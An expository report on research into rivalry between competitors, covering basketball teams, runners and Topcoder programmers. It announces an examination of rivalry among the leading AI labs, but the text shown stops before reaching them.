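# The psychology of rivalry between organizations, and the rivalries of the leading AI labs

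## What rivalry is and how it differs from competition

A number of social psychologists and management researchers now define rivalry as a relationship between competitors that makes beating one particular opponent matter more than the prize alone would warrant. Competition is broader and includes any situation in which one party's success comes at the expense of another's, whether or not they know each other. Researchers who study competition usually look at the size of the prize, how many people want it and each one's odds of getting it. Those who study rivalry also look at who the opponent is and what has happened between the two before. The evidence on rivalry comes mostly from athletes, students and employees, and it is harder to say whether the findings also apply to companies, including those building the most advanced AI systems.

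Two contests with the same prize can matter very differently to the same competitor, and research on rivalry tries to explain why. A National Basketball Association team plays 82 games in a regular season, and every win counts the same in the standings. Yet Magic Johnson of the Los Angeles Lakers circled the games against Boston as soon as the schedule came out, and divided his season into "The Two and the other 80". Larry Bird, who played for Boston, looked up Johnson's statistics first thing every morning and claimed not to care about anything else. Part of this is explained by Boston being a strong team that Los Angeles might meet again in the finals. But Bird's habit is harder to explain that way, because knowing how Johnson had played against other teams did very little for Bird's own results.

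### The definition

*The Psychology of Rivalry* (Kilduff, Elfenbein and Staw, 2010) opened with those two players and proposed the definition that later studies have built on. It defines rivalry as a subjective competitive relationship that one actor (a person, group or organization) has with another, and that increases the first actor's psychological involvement and perceived stakes "independent of the objective characteristics of the situation". Gavin Kilduff, who teaches management at New York University, gives a shorter definition in his dissertation, also titled *The Psychology of Rivalry*. There, rivalry is a competitive relationship that increases the psychological stakes of a contest without changing the objective stakes.

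So the definition depends on two kinds of stakes. Objective stakes are what a contest is worth in money, customers, talent or power, whoever the opponent is. Psychological stakes are what winning or losing means for a competitor's self-worth and status. In *Whatever It Takes to Win*, Kilduff, Galinsky and colleagues (2016) split psychological stakes into two parts that a questionnaire can measure: how much a person's self-esteem depends on the result, and how much the person worries about how others see them compared with this opponent.

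Status is hard to classify. The 2010 definition includes reputation among the objective stakes that an analyst must hold constant, while the 2016 paper counts concern about status as psychological. One way to reconcile them is to treat reputation as an objective stake to the extent that it brings in customers or recruits, and as a psychological one to the extent that the competitor cares about it beyond that. The two can be hard to separate in practice, because a company that loses face to a well-known opponent may also lose staff.

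Rivalry exists in the minds of competitors, so an analyst cannot infer it from their positions in a market or a league table. It is also felt toward a known opponent. In what the 2016 paper calls structural competition, the parties simply want the same scarce thing, so opponents differ only in how much of a threat they pose. A rival, by contrast, is not interchangeable with an equally threatening opponent. Kilduff and his coauthors compare rivalry to friendship, which also comes in degrees, grows out of repeated dealings, and can exist on one side only.

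Kilduff, Elfenbein and Staw call prior interaction central to rivalry, and argue that past contests leave a "competitive residue" that keeps shaping behaviour long after the contests have any practical relevance. The later papers treat a shared history as something that tends to produce rivalry, but not as a precondition. *When Rivalry Backfires* (Grad, Riedl and Kilduff, 2026) treats similarity, repeated competition and close results the same way, and cites experiments in which mild to moderate rivalry formed after only a few interactions, even online. A newcomer could therefore feel rivalry toward an established opponent after very little direct contact, though the theory makes this less likely than rivalry between old opponents.

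Kilduff, Elfenbein and Staw add that rivalry may lead competitors away from economically rational behaviour, for example into giving up gains of their own to limit a rival's. An economist could reply that the competitor wants to beat this opponent, among other things, and pursues that goal sensibly. That seems fair, but a model that counts only money, customers and talent will still leave out this desire, which is directed at one opponent and not at others.

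### The older usage

In economics and business strategy, "rivalry" has mostly been another word for competition. In 1949 the psychologist Morton Deutsch gave the standard situational definition of competition as a setting that links the participants' goals negatively, so that one reaches his goal only if the other fails. This definition applies no matter who the participants are. Laboratory studies likewise typically paired a volunteer with a stranger (or with an accomplice of the experimenter) and asked each to solve more puzzles than the other. Classical economic theory went further and treated competition as a property of the whole market, with firms as anonymous actors inside it.

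Strategy researchers who followed Michael Porter's *Competitive Strategy* (1980) did study particular pairs of firms. They used "interfirm rivalry" to mean the exchange of competitive moves, such as entering a market or launching a product. They found that these moves depend on how similar two firms are in size and resources and how much their markets overlap, but they said much less about the two firms' history with each other. Kilduff and colleagues also object that competitive moves are only one possible result of rivalry, and that market conditions can produce the same moves without it. An author who reports intense rivalry between two companies may therefore mean only that they respond to each other's price cuts.

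Both usages are still current. Grad, Riedl and Kilduff write that economics, strategy and organization theory have traditionally treated the two words as synonyms. The study of competition is similarly split. In *What is the Psychology of Competition?*, Garcia and Tor (2024) note that common definitions stress objective features, such as a zero-sum contest with winners and losers, whereas psychologists mainly study what competitors feel, perceive and intend. In what follows, "competition" refers to the situation and "rivalry" to the felt relationship.

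### Four cases

Two employees who have never dealt with each other may feel a great deal of pressure and work late every night when competing for a large bonus. Grad and colleagues use almost exactly this example, and say that the two are competing but should feel little rivalry, because all of the pressure comes from the bonus. If one of them were replaced by another stranger of equal ability, nothing would change for the other.

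The tennis players Pete Sampras and Andre Agassi feuded in public at a charity match in 2010, long after their real contests were over. Kilduff and colleagues count this as rivalry, as their definition requires, even though nothing was at stake. They treat rivalry as part of competition, but they say people are competing in the relevant sense if they see themselves as competing, whether or not any reward is on offer. Rival athletes, for example, may feel that they are competing while they train in the off-season.

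In a third case, only one side cares. A small firm compares its results every quarter with those of the market leader, whose managers hardly think about the small firm. Under the definition, the small firm's managers feel rivalry and the leader's do not, provided that the feeling goes beyond what the leader's actual hold on the market would explain. Evidence about one side's feelings is not evidence about the other's, so researchers have to establish each separately.

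Two firms might fight hard only because their markets overlap. Each cuts prices when the other does to avoid losing customers, and would do exactly the same against any other firm with the same products. A strategy researcher who follows Porter would call this rivalry, but under the psychological definition it is only competition. That classification depends on market overlap being the firms' sole reason for fighting, which an outsider watching the price cuts cannot directly check.

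Firms that compete in many of the same markets sometimes hold back from attacking one another, which strategy researchers call mutual forbearance. Kilduff, Elfenbein and Staw attribute this to fear of retaliation, and suggest that the feeling of rivalry may persist and show up in some other area. If they are right, neither a quiet market nor a price war is enough to show whether two firms are rivals.

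### Comparison and dislike

Much of what looks like rivalry might be ordinary social comparison. The psychologist Leon Festinger proposed in 1954 that people evaluate themselves by comparison with others, particularly those of similar ability. They also want to keep improving and to close any gap that puts them behind, and these two desires together make them compete. Garcia, Tor and Schiff (2013), in *The Psychology of Competition*, developed this into a model of when people compete hardest. Its central variable is "comparison concerns", the desire to reach or keep a superior position relative to others. These concerns grow when the activity matters to the person's sense of self, when the other party is similar, and when the two are personally close. They also depend on the situation, and grow when competitors are near the top of a ranking or few in number, for example.

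In some of the experiments behind the model, the competitors had no history with each other. Participants chose between a deal that paid them and a competitor $500 each and one that paid them $600 and the competitor $800. They leaned more toward the equal, less profitable deal when both parties ranked near the top than when both ranked in the middle. In another study, undergraduates took a short, easy quiz against either 10 or 100 competitors, with money on offer for speed. Those facing 10 finished significantly faster and were about as accurate. Group membership can have a similar effect. University of Michigan students deciding where their own group and a group from Harvard should stay on a joint trip tended to prefer a one-star motel for everybody over a two-star hotel for themselves and a four-star hotel for Harvard. They were more willing to choose the better but unequal hotels when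 the other group also came from Michigan.

People in such experiments care about relative standing, meaning their position compared with a competitor's rather than their own result, and they don't need a relationship with the competitor to do so. If the ranking changes, this concern should move to whoever is now close, but rivalry should stay with the old opponent for some time after he has dropped back. The 2016 paper explicitly separates its definition from work that uses "rivalry" for competitors of neighbouring rank. The two ideas still overlap. Similarity contributes to both, and a person who repeatedly compares himself with the same opponent may come to use that opponent as a routine yardstick. Garcia and colleagues list personal history as another possible cause of comparison concerns, but in 2013 they knew of no research that directly linked the two.

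If a company kept watching an old opponent while a newcomer overtook them both, that would be good evidence that rivalry differs from competition. Kilduff gives a possible example in *The Upsides and Dark Sides of Rivalry*, a strategy+business interview about his research. He says the three big American carmakers were intent on beating one another in the 1980s and did not take Japanese manufacturers seriously until the Japanese companies had won a large part of the market. But this is an illustration from an interview, and the carmakers may have had an outdated picture of the industry, with no special wish to beat each other. Kilduff, Elfenbein and Staw cite research which found that managers' ideas of who their main competitors are often reflect past conditions.

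Rivalry also differs from dislike. Bird and Johnson respected each other and eventually became good friends. The executives of British Airways and Virgin Atlantic, who ended up in a libel case, probably felt no such respect, but the 2010 paper treats both pairs as rivals. Kilduff and colleagues tried to separate rivalry from dislike in a small experiment at Ohio State University, whose great rival is the University of Michigan. They told 70 students they would interact with someone from Michigan or from one of two other universities of similar academic rank, and asked how much they disliked the other university and its people. The students behaved differently toward the supposed Michigan student even after the researchers adjusted for dislike and for the tangible stakes the students saw between the universities.

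In an interview with Gies College of Business (2021), the social psychologist David Reinhard described a rival as part of how a competitor sees himself. He conjectured that once the competitor stops seeing the rival in that way, the rival may become an enemy, and the competitor may treat him differently because hurting him no longer feels like losing part of himself.

### Telling rivalry from objective threat

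Rivalry is hard to study outside the laboratory mainly because the opponents most likely to become rivals usually also pose the greatest competitive threat. Similar competitors want the same customers and recruits. Competitors who meet frequently have more chances to take something from each other, and when two are evenly matched, a little extra effort is more likely to decide the result. Any of these conditions would make a competitor try harder out of self-interest alone. Kilduff, Elfenbein and Staw acknowledge that in their own study of college basketball, neighbouring teams may feel more rivalry partly because local fans and promising players are at stake when they meet.

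Business anecdotes rarely show whether a company acted out of rivalry or ordinary competition. Kilduff and his coauthors say that Boston Scientific, a medical device maker, overpaid for Guidant largely because it was bidding against its rival Johnson & Johnson. They may well be right, but keeping an asset from a close competitor is worth money, and in any auction the bidder who most overestimates the asset's value tends to win. To show that rivalry raised the price, we would need to know what Boston Scientific would have paid against an equally threatening bidder with whom it had no history, and nobody can observe that.

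Researchers have found partial ways around the problem. One is to measure the objective stakes and adjust for them. In a study of Italian football, the 2016 paper used the gap between two teams in the league table as a rough measure of how much a match was worth, and acknowledged that the measure was imperfect. Another is to hold the stakes constant. In one of the paper's experiments, every participant played a car dealer selling a piece of equipment, with the same money to gain. Half read that the buyer was a dealer who had been evenly matched with them for about 20 years, and half that he had opened only recently. The perceived stakes may still have differed, because a dealer who has held his own for two decades may look like a bigger threat to future sales than a beginner does. Random assignment can work better. Grad, Riedl and Kilduff studied programming contests in which the platform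 assigned entrants to groups at random, so luck decided how much rivalry each programmer faced.

None of these methods is easy to apply to a handful of large companies, which choose their own markets and are never randomly matched with opponents. An outsider can look for actions that require a company to sacrifice something and that it directs at one competitor but not at others that threaten it as much.

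This report examines four AI companies, or labs. OpenAI, led by Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, led by Dario Amodei, makes the Claude models. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is led by Demis Hassabis and makes Gemini, and Elon Musk's xAI makes Grok. Several of these men have worked with or funded one another, so the labs have the kind of shared past that matters in the theory of rivalry. The labs also sell similar products and recruit from the same small pool of researchers, which would give them reason to compete hard even if their leaders had never met.

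## How rivalry forms between competitors

Kilduff and colleagues expect rivalry to form between competitors who are similar, who have competed many times, and whose past contests were close. In a 2010 paper, they tested this on American college basketball teams, many of which have played each other for decades. They found some support for all three causes, but the geographic distance between two teams predicted rivalry much better than the closeness of their games did.

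### Similarity, repetition and close results

Kilduff and colleagues expect similarity to increase rivalry between competitors, even though similar people usually like each other more and cooperate more readily. This is partly because similarity invites the social comparison in the model by Garcia and colleagues. Similar competitors also tend to want the same identity. Two neighbouring universities may each hope to be the top school in the region, and two runners of the same age and sex may each hope to be the best in their age group, so losing to the other hurts more than losing to someone else. Location matters because a nearby competitor is hard to ignore. It should matter less for companies that sell everywhere, but Kilduff and colleagues cite a study of multinational carmakers in which the distance between two firms' home countries still predicted how often they moved against each other.

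Repeated competition is harder to justify on economic grounds as a source of rivalry, because a past contest should stop mattering once it has no bearing on the next one. Kilduff and colleagues point to an experiment in which people randomly assigned to compete kept competing even after researchers changed the task so that cooperating would serve them better. People also come to dislike something unpleasant more with repeated exposure, and the same may be true of an opponent. In their 2016 paper, Kilduff and colleagues add that once people routinely compare themselves with an opponent, those comparisons have more influence on how they judge themselves. Companies rarely meet in separate matches, so for them repetition could mean a series of product launches or the number of years they have competed in the same market.

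A team that loses by one point can easily imagine having won, because one shot would have changed the result, while a team that loses by 30 has to imagine a completely different game. Psychologists call this counterfactual thinking, and it tends to bring strong emotions. Kilduff and colleagues reason that the brooding and the emotion keep a close contest fresh in memory, so that it comes to mind when the two sides meet again. Past close results also lead both sides to expect more of them, which makes winning matter more, because people care most about succeeding at something moderately difficult.

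Similar competitors are often evenly matched, but not always. Two companies might have the same revenue and market share even though one has won nearly every contract that both bid for. Kilduff and colleagues therefore measure similarity by the competitors' characteristics and evenness by the results of their contests. This distinction helps test whether history matters in its own right. If two teams are equally strong today, each is a threat to the other whatever happened 30 years ago, so an effect of the old results on their rivalry would suggest that history does matter.

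### How the researchers measured rivalry

In September and October 2005, just before the basketball season, Kilduff and colleagues surveyed student sportswriters at all 73 universities in the six major conferences, the leagues in which college teams play many of their games. Each writer rated every other team in the conference as a rival of their own team, from 0 ("not a rival") to 10 ("fierce rival"). Writers were to consider only how strongly their own team felt the rivalry, whether or not the other team felt the same. The researchers did not define rivalry, because a definition that mentioned relationships might have produced the result they were looking for.

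The researchers received 421 responses. They excluded two universities with only one respondent each, writers who knew too little about the team, and a few whose ratings disagreed with their colleagues'. This left 362 writers at 71 universities, about five at each. Agreement within a university was very high, with an average reliability of .93 (1 is perfect), although removing the dissenters raised this figure slightly.

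To check whether players agreed with the sportswriters, the researchers sent the same questions to teams whose contact details they could find. Eleven of the 30 teams replied, with answers from 134 players and 23 coaches. Their ratings correlated with the sportswriters' at .89, which is strong evidence that the writers knew whom the players regarded as rivals. It is weaker evidence of what the players meant by "rival", because a player who gave a neighbouring team a 10 may have felt a special need to beat it or may have been repeating the general view on campus that it was the big game.

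### Separating the pair from the two teams

A high rating can have several sources. The team giving it may regard everybody as a rival, or the opponent may be one that everybody wants to beat. Rivalry in the relational sense is whatever is left after allowing for both. To find it, Kilduff and colleagues used the social relations model, a statistical method that the psychologist David Kenny developed for studying how people perceive one another. It treats team A's rating of team B as a sum:

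*rating = conference average + A's tendency to feel rivalry + B's tendency to attract it + relationship effect + error*

Each team's raters score every other team in the conference, so averaging across opponents can estimate the two tendencies. The method also needs at least two raters at each university to separate a real relationship effect from disagreement among raters.

Oregon State's writers, for example, gave the University of Oregon 10.0, the maximum rating. Their average rating of all their opponents was 5.50, and Oregon's average rating from all its opponents was 5.25. The conference average, calculated from the published ratings, was about 5.3. Based on these averages, we would expect a rating of about 5.4, so the remaining 4.6 points or so are specific to this pair. Oregon also gave Oregon State 10.0, even though Oregon State's average rating from the conference was about 3.4.

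Across all six conferences, relationship effects accounted for 50.4% of the variance in the ratings. Differences in how much rivalry teams attracted accounted for 26.2%, and differences in how much rivalry they felt accounted for only 4.6%, which was not quite statistically significant. The other 18.7% was error. In every conference, relationship effects accounted for more of the variance than the two kinds of team differences combined.

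In *'Hoos vs. Hokies*, a UVA Today interview about his research, the social psychologist Benjamin Converse explains the same division with an example from his own university. University of Virginia fans' competitiveness reflects the fans themselves if they feel it toward every school, and reflects the opponent if everyone feels it toward that school, as they might toward Duke. To establish a rivalry with Virginia Tech, a researcher has to show that Virginia fans feel more competitive with Virginia Tech than they do with other schools, and more competitive with it than other schools' fans do.

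The relationship effect, at 50.4%, includes everything particular to a pair of teams, including practical interests, so it does not measure how much of the rivalry is psychological. If two teams recruit from the same high schools, for instance, each has a good reason to treat the other as a special threat, and that would be part of the relationship effect. The result does rule out the idea that teams simply want to beat whoever is best.

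### Which pairs were rivals

Kilduff and colleagues then looked across 318 pairs of teams for characteristics that predicted each pair's average relationship effect. They adjusted for each team, so that one team's fame or success could not produce the results by itself. They measured evenness by the weaker team's percentage of wins in games between the two, from 0 for a completely lopsided record to 50 for an even one.

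| Difference between pairs | Associated change in rivalry, in rating points |
|---|---|
| 100 miles farther apart | −0.38 |
| In the same state | +2.42 |
| All-time winning percentages 10 points farther apart | −0.5 |
| Projected finish one place farther apart in the conference | −0.12 |
| 10 more games against each other | +0.09 |
| All-time head-to-head record 10 points closer to even | +0.7 |
| Recent games decided by 10 more points on average | −0.6 |

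The figures for distance and state come from a single analysis, and the figure for games played is adjusted for both. The rest come from analyses that each tested one characteristic. Teams also felt more rivalry if their universities were of similar academic quality, but it made no difference whether both were public or both private.

The results on evenness are the paper's best evidence that old contests affect how competitors feel. When the researchers put all-time evenness and evenness over the previous three seasons into the same analysis, only all-time evenness predicted rivalry. For status, too, long-run winning records mattered more than recent ones. In another analysis they compared all-time evenness with similarity in all-time winning records, and only evenness remained significant. Two teams that had split their games were stronger rivals than we would expect from their overall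 records. It is hard to see why a head-to-head record from past decades should change what the next game is worth, so these results suggest that the history itself affects how the teams feel.

The pattern did not hold in the fullest analysis, which included every predictor at once. Recent evenness was significant and all-time evenness was not, so the finding in favour of long-run evenness depends on which other variables are included. Old contests may still matter, because the predictors overlap heavily (evenness and similarity in all-time records correlate at .71) and their separate effects are hard to estimate. The fullest analysis also used fewer pairs, because one conference did not publish projected rankings.

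Geography had a much larger effect. After adjustments for individual teams, distance and being in the same state explained 32% of the variance in relationship effects, and the full set of predictors explained 37%. All-time evenness explained 7% on its own.

### Rivalry that only one side feels

Rivalry in college basketball was mostly mutual. Across 389 pairs, the two teams' ratings of each other as rivals correlated at .64. Once the researchers removed each team's general tendencies to feel and to attract rivalry, the correlation rose to .85.

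The adjustment raises the figure because some teams attract far more rivalry than others, even though teams feel about the same amount. Oregon State gave Arizona a rivalry rating of 8.0, for example, while Arizona gave Oregon State 1.75. The teams that attracted the most rivalry included Duke, Kentucky, Arizona and Kansas, which have all been historically successful. A team's winning percentage over the previous three seasons correlated at .82 with the rivalry that opponents felt toward it. Kilduff and colleagues call this a "top dog" effect and conclude that one-sided rivalry in their data comes largely from differences in status, with lower-ranked teams feeling strongly about leaders who mostly do not feel the same about them. They looked for other explanations of why one team in a pair felt more rivalry than the other and found none.

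Leaders may attract so much rivalry because beating a famous team does more for a reputation than beating an obscure one, which would make the effect partly a matter of objective stakes. Opponents may also envy the leader, or hope to gain status by presenting themselves as its rival. This last possibility is a reason to interpret public statements carefully, since a company that talks constantly about beating the market leader may want customers to think of the two as equals.

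The sports researchers David Tyler and Joe Cobbs measure imbalance by asking fans to divide 100 "rivalry points" among their team's opponents instead of rating each one separately, according to Know Rivalry's *What is rivalry?* If one team's fans give an opponent 65 points on average and that opponent's fans give 50 back, the imbalance is 15 points. Dividing a fixed total forces fans to choose, so the method shows which opponent matters most to them, but not how much rivalry they feel overall, because someone who barely cares also has to hand out 100 points.

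### A contest as part of a longer story

People keep talking about some games for years, which the number of games played does not explain. Converse and his colleague David Reinhard propose that competitors come to see each contest as another episode in a continuing story. *On Rivalry and Goal Pursuit* (Converse and Reinhard, 2016) reports seven studies comparing how people think about rivals and about other competitors. The first finding was that people were more likely to bring up past contests when explaining why a contest with a rival was important. Converse says in the interview that people talk about what is at stake now when they are asked about an ordinary game. When they are asked about a rivalry game, they may say they have to get back at the other side for winning last time.

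In the next experiment, people saw contests with rivals more as part of a continuing story, and this made them more concerned about their legacy, meaning how others will remember them in the long run. The link makes sense because someone who still cares about a game from ten years ago can expect people to care about today's game ten years from now. In a further study, longer competitive histories went with stronger concern about legacy. Converse and Reinhard then raised this concern directly, and people became more eager and less cautious in pursuing their goals. This last result is about the consequences of rivalry, but it also separates concern about legacy from the history that normally comes with it.

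Converse and Reinhard describe rivalry as a "competitive relational schema". A schema is an organized set of memories and expectations that people use to interpret a new situation, so a competitor with a schema for a particular opponent would automatically see their next contest in light of earlier ones. They later developed this approach with M. Austin in a theory chapter, *Psychology of Rivalry: A Social-Cognitive Approach to Competitive Relationships* (2022).

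This account fits with the basketball theory, but Converse emphasizes how emotional the shared past was. Close losses count, but so do "big victories" and "bitter defeats", which do not need to be close. A team that suffered one humiliating loss might therefore feel intense rivalry despite an uneven record. Converse also says that people in long-standing group rivalries absorb the stories that others tell. A student who arrives on campus this year can care about a game played before she was born, and a new employee could presumably pick up an old grudge in the same way.

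Tyler and Cobbs also include individual events and people among their ten ingredients of rivalry among fans. Their list contains frequent competition, comparable success and geographic closeness, all of which are in the basketball study, but also memorable incidents, extraordinary individuals and the belief that the authorities favour the other side. Several of the ingredients are differences, such as opposed values or one side's long dominance. Kilduff and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, that companies with different business models or cultures may feel a need to prove that their own is better. However, if differences and similarities can both produce rivalry, the theory becomes harder to refute, because any two competitors are alike in some ways and different in others.

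Some evidence for the narrative account comes from outside sport, though it concerns customers. *Rivalry Reference Effect*, a marketing paper, combined two studies of Twitter data with three experiments. It found that consumers engage more with a brand's message when it mentions a rival than when it mentions a competitor that isn't a rival, because they see the mention as part of a continuing story. Companies can therefore benefit from keeping a rivalry alive in public, whether or not their managers feel it.

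### Do these conditions cause rivalry?

The basketball study measured everything at one point in time, so it cannot establish that similarity, repeated competition or evenness came before the rivalry. Kilduff and colleagues point out that conferences may schedule extra games between rivals because fans want to see them, in which case rivalry would produce repeated competition. Rivalry could also produce evenness. If the weaker team tries especially hard against its rival, it will win more of those games than its general record predicts. This would produce the link the researchers found between rivalry and an even record, after allowing for each team's strength, even if the rivalry came first.

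Neighbouring teams also compete for local fans and recruits, so the large effect of distance on rivalry may not be entirely psychological. The study did not measure how much local support or talent was at stake, so its results cannot show how large the psychological part was. This competition is less likely to explain the effect of the number of games, which still predicted rivalry after the researchers controlled for distance and state.

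Kilduff and colleagues report that people in the general population also feel more rivalry toward competitors who are similar to them, have faced them repeatedly and have been evenly matched with them. The pattern is therefore less likely to be peculiar to college sport, but this evidence still consists of people's own descriptions of relationships they already have. In experiments, narrow wins and losses produced rivalry between strangers. The rivalry was mild, but these results are better evidence that being evenly matched is a cause.

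The studies by Converse and Reinhard have a related limit. Randomly assigning people to think about a rival or another competitor is a sound way to learn how thinking about a rival affects them. It tells us less about where rivalry comes from, because the participants already had their rivals before the studies began. People might feel rivalry because of a story about the past, or they might construct the story to explain a rivalry they already feel, and both could easily be true.

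### Competitors with short histories

The basketball study left out most new competitors. To get meaningful records, the researchers included only teams that had spent at least five seasons in their conference and pairs that had met at least three times in the previous three seasons. The first rule alone removed 66 pairs. The results therefore do not show how rivalry develops over the first few years, or whether the newcomers had already become someone's rival.

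In the main analysis, 100 additional games between two teams were associated with about one extra point of rivalry on the 10-point scale. The sample had 563 conference games among 389 pairs in the 2005–06 season, or about one and a half per pair, so two teams would need nearly 70 seasons to play 100 games. If every game had the same effect, rivalry would build very slowly. But the tenth meeting probably matters more than the hundredth, and the experiments with strangers suggest that some rivalry can appear quickly. Companies may also compete every day, which makes it hard to know what would count as one game.

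The two theories make different predictions about young competitors. If rivalry depends mainly on how many contests the competitors have had, there should be little of it between two companies that have competed for three years, however much they threaten each other. If it depends on how powerful the shared experience was, a single event such as a bitter split between founders could make the companies rivals from the beginning. No study has compared these predictions among companies. The basketball finding that made history look most important also cannot be tested on competitors this young, because long-run and recent evenness are nearly the same over a three-year record.

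## How rivalry affects effort and performance

If beating a rival matters more than beating someone else, people should try harder against their rivals. Research on competition in general doesn't settle whether they do. In 1898 the psychologist Norman Triplett observed that cyclists rode faster against each other than alone, but several later experiments found that people who competed were less motivated and got less done than people who cooperated. Kilduff and colleagues point out that most such experiments told strangers to compete, and strangers may see little reason to care who wins. They expected real rivals to be more motivated, and therefore to perform better on tasks that depend more on effort than on precision.

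### Basketball players and runners

Basketball involves both kinds of task. Players can usually defend better by trying harder, but past a certain point trying harder doesn't make their shots more accurate. Kilduff and colleagues therefore predicted better defence in games between fiercer rivals. They compared statistics from the 563 conference games that the teams in their survey played in 2005–06 with the average of the two teams' ratings of each other as rivals. They adjusted for which teams were playing, crowd size and how one-sided bookmakers expected the game to be.

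The results were in the expected direction but small. When the average rating was about 2.3 points higher on the scale from 0 to 10 (one standard deviation), the two teams scored 1.25 fewer points per 100 possessions (1.2%) and blocked 0.33 more shots per game (4.5%). Steals, another sign of active defending, did not increase significantly.

Lower scoring could mean that the defenders did better or that the attackers choked under pressure. To tell these apart, Kilduff and colleagues looked at free throws, which nobody defends. Players who choke should miss more of them, but free-throw accuracy had no significant relationship with rivalry. This makes choking a less likely explanation, and the extra blocked shots suggest the defenders were trying harder.

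A more basic weakness of the study is that fierce rivals are often neighbours, so players might defend harder because local fans and recruits are at stake, even if they felt nothing special about the opponent. The researchers also could not test whether rivalry helps a team win, because both teams usually feel it and good defence by one team shows up as bad attack by the other. They suggest that the effects may be small because top college players try hard in every game.

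Running is simpler to study because nobody is defending and each runner has an individual time. For *Driven to Win* (2014), Kilduff asked 147 people online to recall either a rival or another competitor. Those who recalled a rival reported being more motivated and performing better, according to Science News' *To do your best, find a rival*. He also surveyed 72 members of a running club, and 57% said they had at least one rival in the sport, according to Runner's World's *To Run Faster, Get a Rival*. Among those who had raced at least five times in the past year, about three-quarters had one. But people may be wrong about whether rivals make them run faster, so Kilduff turned to race results.

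He used 74 races from 2004 to 2006 to identify likely rivals among 82 runners. These were pairs of the same sex and similar age who had often entered the same races and finished close together. In 112 races from 2007 to 2009, runners were about 4.92 seconds per kilometre faster when at least one of their rivals was in the race, or about 25 seconds faster over five kilometres, the length of most of the races. They ran faster still when several rivals were present or when they faced someone they had raced for many years.

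Using earlier races to pick the rivals was a good choice, because a fast time in 2008 could not influence who counted as a rival that year. But runners choose which races to enter, and those choices may affect both their times and their opponents. For example, Runner's World mentions that a runner at an out-of-town race may be tired from the journey and is less likely to meet the usual opponents. Thomas Britt, a psychologist at Clemson University, told Science News that Kilduff had tried to rule out other explanations, but that only an experiment could show that rivalry made people faster.

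Pacing is another possible explanation. Kilduff's method picked out people who run at about the same speed, and having such a person in the race might help a runner even if the two had never met. Kilduff replies that the rivals in his data finished 9 seconds per kilometre apart on average, too far apart to have been running side by side. But the gap between a runner and his top rival was only 5 seconds per kilometre, so the top rival could often have been close enough to chase.

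Rivalry may also affect performance between contests. Brian Pike, Kilduff and Adam Galinsky examined postseason results in the major American professional leagues and in college basketball. A team tended to do better in the postseason if its rival had done well the year before, especially if the rival had won the championship, according to Columbia Business School's *Rivalries Drive Success*. One possible explanation is that losing status to a rival motivates a team for months, but the data are again observational, and a strong rival may also have given the team more practical reasons to improve.

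### Programmers in random rooms

Grad and colleagues studied contests on Topcoder, a platform where software developers compete to solve programming problems. In each regular contest, the platform randomly divides entrants into virtual rooms of about 18 people, so they do not choose whom they face. A programmer might land in a room full of old opponents one week and strangers the next, without any change in the problems or the rules.

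Coders have 75 minutes to solve an easy, a medium and a hard problem, worth up to 250, 500 and 1,000 points. They earn more for solving a problem quickly and nothing for a wrong answer. They then have 15 minutes to look for errors in the solutions of others in their room, gaining 50 points for each error they expose and losing 25 for each failed attempt. The best performer becomes the room winner, which usually brings recognition and only occasionally money. Results also change a public skill rating that many coders put on their résumés, so they have a practical reason to do well regardless of who is in the room.

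The main analysis covers 209,361 performances between 2002 and 2019 by coders in the upper of Topcoder's two divisions who had been on the platform for at least a year. Even with random room assignment, coders who enter contests more often build up more history with other coders and also get more practice. Grad and colleagues therefore adjusted for the number of contests each coder had recently entered, and compared coders' results with their own results at other times.

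They could not ask thousands of people how they felt about everybody in the room, so they estimated rivalry from the past year's records. For each pair of coders they counted three things, which correspond to the causes of rivalry in Kilduff's theory. Frequency is the number of contests in which the two were in the same room. Evenness is the number of those contests in which they finished within eight points of each other. Similarity is the number of weeks in which they were within 10 places of each other on the public leaderboard. The score for coders A and B is:

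*rivalry(A, B) = [z(frequency) + z(evenness) + z(similarity)] / √3*

Here *z* is the number of standard deviations above or below the average. This puts the three counts on the same scale, so each has equal weight. In an invented example, Anna has often met Ben but has never met Carl.

| Past year (invented figures) | Average pair | Standard deviation | Anna and Ben | Anna and Carl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
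| Contests in the same room | 3 | 2 | 7 (*z* = +2.0) | 0 (*z* = −1.5) |
| Close finishes | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 (*z* = +1.5) | 0 (*z* = −0.5) |
| Weeks close on the leaderboard | 2 | 5 | 12 (*z* = +2.0) | 0 (*z* = −0.4) |
| Rivalry score | | | 5.5 / √3 = 3.18 | −2.4 / √3 = −1.39 |

A coder has only one result per contest, so Grad and colleagues average these scores across everyone else in the room. If Anna faces 17 strangers like Carl, her average is −1.39. Replacing one of them with Ben raises it to −1.12. They then rescale the averages so that the typical coder in the typical room scores 0 and one standard deviation equals 1. A score of 0 therefore means an ordinary amount of history with the people in the room, not an absence of rivalry.

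### How large the effect is

Coders scored 4.32 more points for each standard deviation of rivalry in their room. The estimate is more than four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. It held when the researchers measured history over periods from three months to a coder's entire time on the platform. But the effect was small, at about 2% of the average score of 214.5 points and less than 2% of the standard deviation of 237. Grad and colleagues estimate that a gain of this size gives a coder a 21.7% chance of finishing at least one place higher in the room.

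Other factors mattered much more than rivalry. Coders scored about 48 points more for each standard deviation of skill. They scored about 23 points less when the best opponent in the room was one standard deviation stronger, presumably because they had less hope of winning. Economists who study contests would expect these effects, since their models focus on the prize and the odds of winning it. Such a model would therefore keep most of its power to predict these coders' scores even if it left out rivalry.

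However, the effect of shared history remained after the researchers separately adjusted for how many people in the room were close to the coder on the current leaderboard. This adjustment should account for ordinary social comparison, and these close competitors did raise performance slightly. The result is better evidence than the running study's because it separates having a history with someone from being at a similar level today.

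The effects in the three main studies are fairly similar in size. Teams in the basketball study scored about 1.2% fewer points per possession, and coders earned about 2% more points. The 4.92-second difference in the running study is about 1.6% for someone who normally runs a kilometre in five minutes. These percentages are not strictly comparable, because the running figure compares races with and without a rival, while the other two are for a one-standard-deviation increase in rivalry. Still, they suggest that rivalry makes a modest difference to people who are already trying, which can be enough to decide a close race.

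Rivalry on Topcoder was probably mild. Coders competed online and, on average, had met each of the others in their room only about three times in the past year. Grad and colleagues think this makes their estimate conservative, which is plausible, but the data cannot show how much larger the effect would be between intense rivals. Someone facing one great rival may also gain little extra motivation from facing several others.

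### Why rivalry might help some people and harm others

Individual coders differed widely from the average. Grad and colleagues use a theory about two states of mind in which people pursue goals to explain these differences. People in a promotion focus attend to gains and ideals and tend to be eager, while people in a prevention focus attend to security and avoiding losses and are more careful. A person can generally tend toward one focus, and a situation can also bring one out.

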